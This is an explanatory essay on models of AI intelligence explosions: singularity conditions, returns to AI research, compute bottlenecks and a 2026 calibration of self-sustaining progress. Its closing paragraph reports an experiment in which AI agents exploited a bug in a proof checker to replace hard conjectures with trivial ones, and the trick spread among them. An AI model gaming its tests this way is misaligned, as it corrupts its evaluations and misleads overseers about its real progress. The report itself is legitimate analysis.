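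The two cases also show that the theorem is a poor guide to speed. A company or government would be much more worried by the case without a singularity, where capability grows from 1 to a 620-digit number in four rounds, or just over two years. From the same start, the case with a singularity takes about 100.6 years to reach that number, and after 99 years capability has risen by only about 415.

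Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the example with yearly rounds, the generation time stayed at one year, but capability doubled in the first round and grew more than 1,800-fold in the fifth, so its average doubling time fell from a year to about five weeks. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, likewise warns that larger gains in one generation need not shorten the next.

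### Solomonoff's model with a minimum time

Chalmers's "speed explosion", in which AI researchers run on the computers they are speeding up, came from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The original model had two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI. When R = 1, a year of spending at the starting price would buy a machine community as large as the human one. If the community stayed the same size, the constant 0.173 would make computing power per dollar double every four years. Growth is faster in the model because spending adds machine researchers to the community. They make computing cheaper, so the same money then buys even more of them.

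Solomonoff calculated that the community would become infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. (An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.) Cutting the spending by 99 percent therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. He wrote that infinities usually show where equations stop being valid, and that the critical assumption was a continued exponential fall in the cost of computing. He still thought it very likely that the community would be at least 100 times as large within about 11 years of machines matching the human one.

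In an afterthought, he suggested that a machine n times as large would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas in far more detail than human scientists can. If so, his equations understated the feedback.

Ord reduces the model to Chalmers's series, in which computer speed doubles after two years, then one, then six months, and so on. These times add up to four years while the speed keeps doubling, so both conditions of the theorem hold and there is a singularity in year 4.

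Now suppose that every doubling takes some minimum time, however fast the researchers think, because a factory has to make the new chips.

| Shortest possible doubling | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years | Speed after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | Undefined | Undefined |
| One month | 64 times | About 260,000 times | About a billion times |
| Three months | 32 times | 512 times | 8,192 times |
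| One year | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times |

Any minimum doubling time removes the singularity, because the doublings get shorter only until they reach the minimum, and from then on the growth is exponential. Whether that growth is still explosive depends on the length of the minimum. In the same model, a minimum of one month still gives a billionfold increase in six years, which almost anyone would call an explosion, while a minimum of one year gives something much closer to the ordinary history of computing.

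### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of improvement, such as an AI system rewriting the software that surrounds a model, can take seconds, but a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore expects that an intelligence explosion, if one happens, could go through several phases:

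1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The percentage growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off, and the whole curve turns out to be S-shaped.

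Suppose, using invented numbers, that each round of improvement raises capability by 10 percent and the first round takes a year. AI then makes each round 10 percent shorter than the last, down to a minimum of one month. Reaching that minimum takes 24 rounds and about nine years, during which capability rises tenfold. After that, capability roughly triples every year.

If the rounds had kept shrinking, there would have been a singularity in year 10. With the minimum round length, capability in year 10 is only about 23 times its starting level. A hyperbola fitted to the first nine years would match them well but predict the following year very badly. By year 20, capability would still be up about two millionfold, unless it had reached a ceiling first.

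This sequence depends on each round multiplying capability by a constant factor. If each round instead adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear once the rounds reach their minimum length. Capability could also reach its ceiling before the rounds reach their minimum length, in which case the fast exponential phase might never happen.

### Delays and the strength of feedback

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences studies how quickly a small improvement in AI's research ability grows over successive rounds. This is a different question about delays from Ord's, which is whether growth can reach infinity.

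His model has a reproduction number, much like the number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

This R is unrelated to Solomonoff's rate of spending. The feedback strength, a, is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. The fraction χ is the share of this increase that remains after testing, training and the other steps on the way to a new system. The last term, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from round to round if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Burtsev measures capability as the logarithm of how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen. R above 1 therefore corresponds to r above 1 in the equation at the start of this section when the fall in cost itself is the measure.

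The delay limits how fast the gains can grow, because each round multiplies them by at most about R, but it does not affect whether R is above 1. If R is 1.5 and a round takes six months, a small gain needs at least ten months to double, however many researchers and chips a company has. Halving the length of a round cuts this minimum to five months. In Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear reactor, the few neutrons that came out after a delay similarly lengthened the doubling time from a tenth of a second to two minutes.

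Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback, always with a delay of six months. Capability starts at 0 and cannot pass 1. He placed human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8.

| Feedback strength (a) | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

At a feedback strength of 0.5, R never rises above 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. At a strength of 3, R rises above 1 temporarily but falls back well before AI reaches human level, though the time saved is permanent. R ends up below 1 in every case because progress gets harder without limit as capability approaches the ceiling. A new research method could raise the ceiling and start another burst.

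These are demonstrations, not forecasts. Nobody had measured the feedback strengths, so Burtsev chose values that would produce different outcomes, and he based the 24 years on surveys of experts. The useful result is that feedback shortens the step from human level to superintelligence much more than it shortens the wait for human level.

In the model, looking at one laboratory at a time can also be misleading. Suppose that every gain at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a new gain there and, because ideas leak, 0.5 of a gain at the other. Each laboratory's own feedback would fade, but together they have an R of 1.2, because a gain of 1 at both becomes 1.2 at both in the next round. Burtsev also simulated groups of three laboratories, again choosing the amounts of sharing himself. Those that share a lot go from human level to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years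 for more secretive ones, even though the sharing laboratories put in 20 percent less effort.

### Can measurements show which path AI is on?

Ord warns that researchers cannot predict the future by measuring r today unless they already know the form of the equation. Whether there is a singularity depends on the returns at every level of capability, including levels no one has reached, and today's returns could weaken or strengthen later. An r above 1 over some range is therefore only limited evidence for an explosion.

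Small errors in r near the border also lead to very different forecasts. With the starting values in our first table, capability doubles in 1.44 years if r is 0.9 and in 1.34 years if r is 1.1, a difference of about five weeks. Few measurements of AI progress are precise enough to detect a gap that small. Yet in year 20, capability is up about a thousandfold if r is 0.9 and infinite if r is 1.1.

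Rising growth rates do not settle whether self-improvement will explode either. Ord imagines that some measure of intelligence grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure is up about 310-fold after a year but never reaches infinity, even though the first months look like the start of a hyperbola.

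Fast progress does not show that feedback is causing it. In Burtsev's model, more money, chips or staff can speed up progress without changing R, and a system that has just passed R = 1 may at first look ordinary. He would look for evidence that each gain in AI's research ability makes the next one easier to produce.

Ord suggests also tracking the generation time, and says governments might require leading AI companies to report it. This is sensible because companies know how long their training runs take, whereas nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. If the generation time stopped falling, that would suggest growth was settling into an exponential. It would not show how fast that growth was, since each round could still bring a large gain.

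### A tenfold speed-up without an explosion

Progress can also become dangerously fast without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, the curve of progress would keep its shape, but a decade of progress at the human pace would take one year. Ord points out that this would bring many of the dangers of an explosion, such as leaving society too little time to react.

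Even steady progress can seem sudden. Sandberg describes a sketch by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises steadily from a very low level. People barely notice differences between simple machines, so little seems to happen until AI passes quickly through the narrow range of human ability.

A constant speed-up also affects whether slowing progress can reach human level soon. In the earlier example of one present and four futures, the linear path took 50 years to reach human level, the square-root path 75 and the logarithmic path about 160. If all the research went ten times as fast from today, they would take 5 years, 7.5 years and about 16. Gains on the square-root and logarithmic paths would still shrink in the same way, but they would come much sooner. The path that levels off at 90 would approach its limit ten times as fast but would still never reach 100.

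## How large are the returns to AI research?

AI progress may not slow down even if ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argues they do. A discovery that reduces the compute needed to run AI lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the pace of progress depends on whether the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain this with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of AI. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18. Progress then slows down, because two systems need three months to write six papers and four systems need four and a half months to write 18.

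Now suppose that the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. Ideas still get harder to find, since each doubling needs 50% more papers than the last. But two systems write three papers in a month and a half, and four systems finish the third doubling in just over a month. Progress speeds up, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The pace would stay constant if each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of systems also doubles each time.

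### The Jones model

Most recent estimates use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it is

growth rate of A = θI^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The growth rate is the percentage rate.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41 percent faster, because some repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size produces exponential growth. If β is 1, the same team's percentage growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles.

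With a constant number of human researchers and any β above 0, the growth rate of efficiency falls towards zero. Research effort has to keep growing to hold that rate steady, and efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio is the return to research. If it is 2 and research effort doubles every four years, efficiency doubles every two years.

Suppose now that AI does all the research. The supply of AI labour equals the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. If we put CA in place of I, the model becomes

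growth rate of A = θC^λ × A^(λ − β)

With a fixed stock of chips, C does not change. The growth rate therefore rises with efficiency if λ is greater than β, which is the same as a return to research above 1. (Some authors call this return r, but it is not the growth exponent r of the general equation, which here equals 1 + λ − β.)

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the return is 1.5. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and a thousandfold gain takes just under three years. If β is 0.8 instead, the return is 0.75, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, and the same gain takes about ten years.

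A similar loop may have operated in human history, in which more people had more ideas and the resulting technology could feed more people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites the economist Michael Kremer (1993), who found that over the past million years population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size.

Ord regards this kind of "labour explosion" as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent. But the model assumes that a single measure of efficiency covers both training and running AI systems. Researchers usually measure the computation needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI workers depends on the computation needed to run one, and the two can fall at different rates.

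### What chips and the wider economy suggest

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. This paper is the source of Thorstad's figure for chips, an eighteenfold fall in the industry's research productivity between 1971 and 2014.

This still implies a high return to research. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, doubling about every ten years, while chip capacity doubled about every two. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, a return of 5. Forethought reports similar estimates by Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though these may be somewhat too high. But as with Bostrom's equation, a high return for chips would lead to acceleration only if research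 ability kept pace with computing power.

The return for the economy as a whole is much lower. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 for US productivity, assuming λ is 1. This gives a return of 0.32, so each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the last. An economy like that would be far from self-sustaining acceleration even if machines did all its research.

These numbers are uncertain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a fuller version of the model to the same US data for 1948 to 2014 and got a return of about 0.25. But productivity and research effort had both risen so steadily that the data could hardly separate λ from β. For that purpose, the 67 years of data contained about as much information as three independent observations. The fit could not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra research had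 no effect on productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho concluded that people who believe more researchers made the US economy more productive must believe it for other reasons.

It is also hard to decide whose research to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because it depended on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up all the relevant research. Chips pose the same problem, and critics have argued that the result for Moore's law changes under other reasonable counts. The return looks lower with a narrow count of specialists, which usually starts small and grows quickly, than with a broad count, which usually starts larger and grows more slowly.

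### Estimates for software

Software is more relevant to whether an explosion could happen on existing chips. Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a free chess program. They treated a new version as twice as efficient if it was about 99 rating points stronger, since doubling the program's computing power adds roughly that much. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day to try out changes.

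Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4. This quick method works if growth has settled to a steady rate, but Stockfish's had not. The full model gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and a return of 0.83, about a third of the quick estimate. At that return, 23 percent more tests a year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year.

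For four other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress. They estimated research effort from the number of people publishing papers.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Return to research | 90% range | Quick estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Not constant | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
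| Logic-puzzle solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The range for chess is converted from the standard error of 0.15. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for solvers is entirely above 1. The efficiency figure for solvers also has the weakest support, because it combines another study's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The ranges are valid only if the model is right and the number of authors is a good measure of effort.

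Even the chess estimate may not be causal, because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. Some of the apparent effect of testing would then be due to the ideas.

The chess result also shows that a return below 1 need not mean a rapid slowdown. The return determines whether each doubling takes longer or shorter than the last, and the difference between β and λ determines by how much. With Stockfish's values, if the program had done its own research, each doubling would have taken only 6 percent longer than the last. A thousandfold gain would have taken 13 times as long as the first doubling, compared with ten times under exponential growth. With the same return but a λ of 1, it would have taken 21 times as long.

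### From other software to AI

Forethought used these results to estimate the return for AI research. Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to computer vision, at about 1.4, and noted that a preliminary analysis by Epoch had found a return at least as high for language models. They then raised the estimate for two reasons. Improvements such as better prompting, further training and faster running multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and this might double the return. Efficiency figures also mostly miss new abilities, and counting these might double it again. Their resulting best guess was 1 to 4.

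Eth and Davidson also looked at algorithms in general. The median improvement was 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7 percent a year, which suggests a return of about 4. They advised treating this figure with particular caution. Close to half of the types of algorithm had hardly improved, so if a few more had failed to improve, the median, and therefore the estimated return, would have been near zero.

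Finally, they lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, and an explosion on fixed hardware would lack that growth. The doublings and the final cut are judgements rather than measurements. The cut matters most, because the range started at 1 before it and has 1 in the middle after it.

The next table shows how much the pace of progress depends on where the true value lies in that range. It uses Forethought's model and assumes no duplicated effort and a first doubling that takes one month. At the pace Forethought estimated for 2025, a doubling every six months, the two gains in the table would take two and a half years and five years, respectively.

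| Return to research | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 years | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

With a return of 0.7, two and a half years of software progress would still take only ten months. AI software would improve about thirtyfold in that time, when AI could already do all of its own research, though Forethought calls this a fizzle. With a return of 2 or more, five years of progress would take about three months, and the model would soon give values that no real system could reach.

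The first doubling takes only a month because the switch to AI researchers would itself greatly increase research effort. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. They guessed that this would cut the doubling time from six months to one or two.

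They acknowledged that the first such systems might be far less productive. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. The first doubling would then take longer, and all the times in the table would increase in proportion.

### Can several weak loops add up to an explosion?

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. But better AI could help design better chips, and the money it earns could pay for more of them. A software feedback loop that would fade by itself can then become part of a larger loop that keeps going, as with the two laboratories in Burtsev's model.

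*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the Jones model to several fields of research that help one another. In this model, growth explodes if the technological links between the fields and the extra research that a richer economy can afford are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, complete automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years.

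The 5 percent is more surprising than the six years. It suggests that an explosion would not need robots to run the whole economy, or AI to do most of the world's science. But the simulation makes the demanding assumption that software research is already fully automated. The result also depends on the speed of automation, since the abstract says that bottlenecks do not change it if tasks are automated fast enough.

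Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration without the others, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips. These are opinions, but their order fits the evidence that chip research has had higher returns than software research. Ranking the loops by how quickly they could work would roughly reverse that order, since new software can be ready in days and a new chip factory takes years.

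### How fast are AI algorithms improving?

Estimating the return for AI itself requires the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. The estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collected in September 2026 differ widely.

| Improvement in efficiency each year | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) |
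| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) |
| 3-fold | Initial training of language models (Ho and colleagues, 2024) |
| 3.5-fold | The whole process of making a model (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) |
| 10-fold | The whole process of making a model (Ho, 2026) |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of 27 over three years. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it falls by a factor of 1,000. Estimates differ partly because some cover only initial training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out later training in skills such as reasoning. They also differ because companies have published little about how much computing power they have used since 2024. Researchers infer efficiency from the part of a model's improvement that extra computing power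 cannot explain, so if they misjudge the computing power, they also misjudge the efficiency of the algorithms.

The gap between small and large models suggests that some new algorithms save a lot of computation only in very large training runs. If so, a single figure for efficiency growth describes progress at one scale, and might not hold if companies stopped making their models bigger.

### The calibration of September 2026

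In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a test of whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They multiplied three numbers:

return to research × increase in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

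To calculate the return to research, they assumed that efficiency triples every year, following the 2024 estimate. Research effort combines people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Staff at the leading companies had grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assumed that effort also triples. The return is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, which gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

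The third number, 6.5, comes from how index scores rise with training computation, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the index score by about 4.5 points, and a tenfold gain raises it by about 15.

That leaves the increase in research effort per point, for which there is almost no direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculated the minimum needed to meet the condition. It is 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, so each point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

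One pass around the loop shows why. A 10 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, that gain raises effort by close to 10 percent. With a return of 1, this leads to another efficiency gain of about 10 percent, so the loop just sustains itself. The index's arbitrary scale doesn't affect this result. If Epoch doubled every score, the same efficiency gain would add twice as many points, each adding half as much to research effort.

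To test whether AI had reached the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared its effect on productivity at two times. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. On these figures, AI progress could not yet sustain its own acceleration.

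The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and concerns people's work, which is only one input to research. According to one estimate the economists cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If a fourfold gain applied only to that third, total research effort would rise by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point.

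But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is increasing. Suppose the first ten points made researchers 1.3 times as productive, and the last six raised that to 4 times. Each of the first ten would have added less than 3 percent to productivity, and each of the last six about 20 percent, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published measurements that would show whether anything like this has happened.

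### How easily does the verdict change?

The result is very sensitive to the return to research. The thresholds below come from putting other growth rates into the same formula, and the last column compares them with the 9 percent estimate.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per index point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.83 | 18% | No |
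| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.14 | 13% | No |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.10 | 7% | Yes |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.43 | 11% | No |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1.00 | 15% | No |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the conclusion reverses. With effort tripling, efficiency growth of about sevenfold a year is enough to reverse it. But if effort grows more than about 3.7-fold a year, even tenfold growth in efficiency is not enough. Faster growth in effort makes the test harder to pass because the test is about what AI could achieve without more staff or chips. If companies needed a huge increase in effort to get their recent gains, each unit of effort achieved less.

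Research effort may well have grown more than threefold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. It did not report the starting share, so outsiders can't tell how much this growth changes total research effort. If the share started at 0.01 percent, it reached only 1 percent, but if it started at 0.5 percent, it reached half of the company's research computing power.

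The return of 1 also comes from dividing one growth rate by another. This quick method gave almost three times the right answer for chess. If it overestimated the return for AI by as much, the true return would be about a third, and each index point would have to raise research productivity by more than 40 percent. The method was much more accurate for computer vision, which is closer to language models. But it works only when growth is steady, so it is likely to be least reliable when AI starts to change the pace of research.

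Company spending provides another way to estimate the gain per index point. Earlier work suggests that one more point is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same model. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If a point is worth 30 percent more copies, that share would have to be about half to reach the 15 percent threshold, while at 15 percent more copies even the whole budget would fall just short. A 7 percent threshold would require a quarter to a half of the budget.

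The 15 to 30 percent figure uses 2023 data and combines two studies of different tasks, so it may not apply to current models. Still, this method has an advantage over asking engineers how much faster they feel, because a company can look up what it spends.

In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine economists, called the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Because the answer changes so easily, their caution is a fairer reading of the numbers than simply concluding that AI is below the threshold. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty considerably by publishing how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024 and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

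## What could stop the feedback?

Suppose a research project takes ten months. The researchers spend nine of them writing code and analysing results, and one waiting for a training run to finish. If AI did the nine months of work instantly, the project would still take a month, so research would be ten times faster. A better AI could not speed it up further unless somebody also shortened the training run. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI made the nine months of work ten times faster instead of instant, the project would take 1.9 months, and research would be only 5.3 times faster.

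An explosion needs the speed-up to keep growing, which requires the slow part to keep shrinking. If the slow part falls from a tenth of the original work to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 100 times. So for each possible bottleneck, it matters how large the slow part is and whether better AI would shrink it.

### Do more researchers help if the chips stay the same?

Researchers test most ideas in AI by training models, which takes chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90 percent went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. AI systems that do research also need chips to run, so a company that runs more of these systems has fewer chips left for experiments.

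Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Left and right shoes are perfect complements. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It starts at zero, and is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. The next table shows how total research effort changes when the number of researchers grows but computing power doesn't, if the two inputs matter equally at the start.

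| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times | 330 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the total.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that decade. If computing power and labor are good substitutes, the companies should have bought a lot more computing power per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

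Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, rather than computing power as such. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements.

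The two results lead to opposite forecasts. If the inputs are substitutes, an explosion on existing chips depends on the return to research. If they are complements, it could happen only if proportional improvements became easier to find as algorithms got better. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Some of the wages come from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu estimated research computing power from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies that OpenAI spent nine times as much on research as on training that year. Using the wrong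 ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but both results could be wrong if it changed. The second result is more vulnerable to this error, because a constant ratio means that no company's capacity for large experiments ever changed. The constant ratio also puts training computing power on both sides of the fitted equation, so the very close fit is not reassuring.

Eth and Davidson had responded to the general worry in their Forethought report a few months earlier. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If a laptop could train a system the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Tireless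 AI researchers could find bugs before a run starts and stop the run as soon as the result is clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts or the software around an existing model.

More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments only if the experiments can stay small. Suppose an algorithm makes all training ten times as efficient. Researchers who can learn what they need from a model of fixed ability can run ten times as many experiments. But if they have to test each idea close to the size of the newest model, and the company uses the same algorithm to make that model better, they can run no more than before. Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that experiments have to be this large. Eth and Davidson also concede that past researchers may have made the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, which would make research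 on a fixed stock of chips harder than the historical record suggests.

Cunningham and colleagues propose an inexpensive way to learn more, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If these inputs are strong complements, doubling only one should help very little.

### How long will research need human judgement?

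AI might do most of the research and still need people for a few tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that complement one another, so the ones only people can do limit overall progress. The share of tasks that need people shrinks as AI improves, and the rate at which it shrinks is one of the model's main quantities.

We can see why with the ten-month project if we now suppose that the slow month is human work. If each doubling in the level of AI technology halves the human share, ten doublings cut it from a tenth to about a ten-thousandth, and the maximum speed-up rises from 10 to about 10,000. If ten doublings halve the share only once, the maximum rises to just 20. The model describes when AI can replace human thinking, but it leaves out shortages of the computing power that research also needs for training and experiments.

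The task people expect to keep longest is deciding which ideas are worth testing, often called research taste. Cunningham and colleagues collect mixed evidence on how well AI does this. In one study, reviewers rated AI-generated ideas for AI research highly compared with human ones, while in another, AI was weak at both taste and execution. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. AI can evidently improve at research taste, but single decisions are much easier to test than the choice of a research programme that yields useful results after three years.

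A METR test from July 2026 suggests that buying more AI labour doesn't yet replace good judgement. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which enthusiasts compete. METR estimated from interviews that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and Shetty compare this to picking apples, with the agents quickly taking the low ones and then finding hardly any more. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run on one task, so it may say little about newer models or about research in general.

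### Can AI learn tasks that nobody can mark?

Language models need ever more text as they grow, and people don't write it fast enough. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that companies will run out of new high-quality text later this decade. Models can generate their own text, but a model that learns naively from its own output tends to stop improving or get worse.

This problem has a solution in some fields. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. It searched for better moves than its neural network first suggested, then trained the network on the results. A language model can similarly spend a long time on a problem and then learn from its best answers, but this requires a way to tell which answers are best. In chess the rules decide who won, and in mathematics a computer can check the proof. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*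 warns that where there is no such test, performance may level off even if computing power is unlimited.

Researchers disagree about how seriously a data shortage would affect the feedback loop. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one view is that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data, such as filtering out bad text or paying experts to write practice problems. Filtering seems to give a one-time boost, but AI could help design practice problems, and the gains from that might continue for much longer. The opposite view is that most new algorithms let a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

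Automatic tests can also fail because AI learns to exploit them. *From AGI to ASI* describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A company that trained its next model on those scores would have recorded rapid progress in mathematics while the model learned to cheat. Rapid self-improvement therefore needs tests that improve about as fast as the AI does. AI can help write them, but nobody yet knows how to test general ability far above human level.

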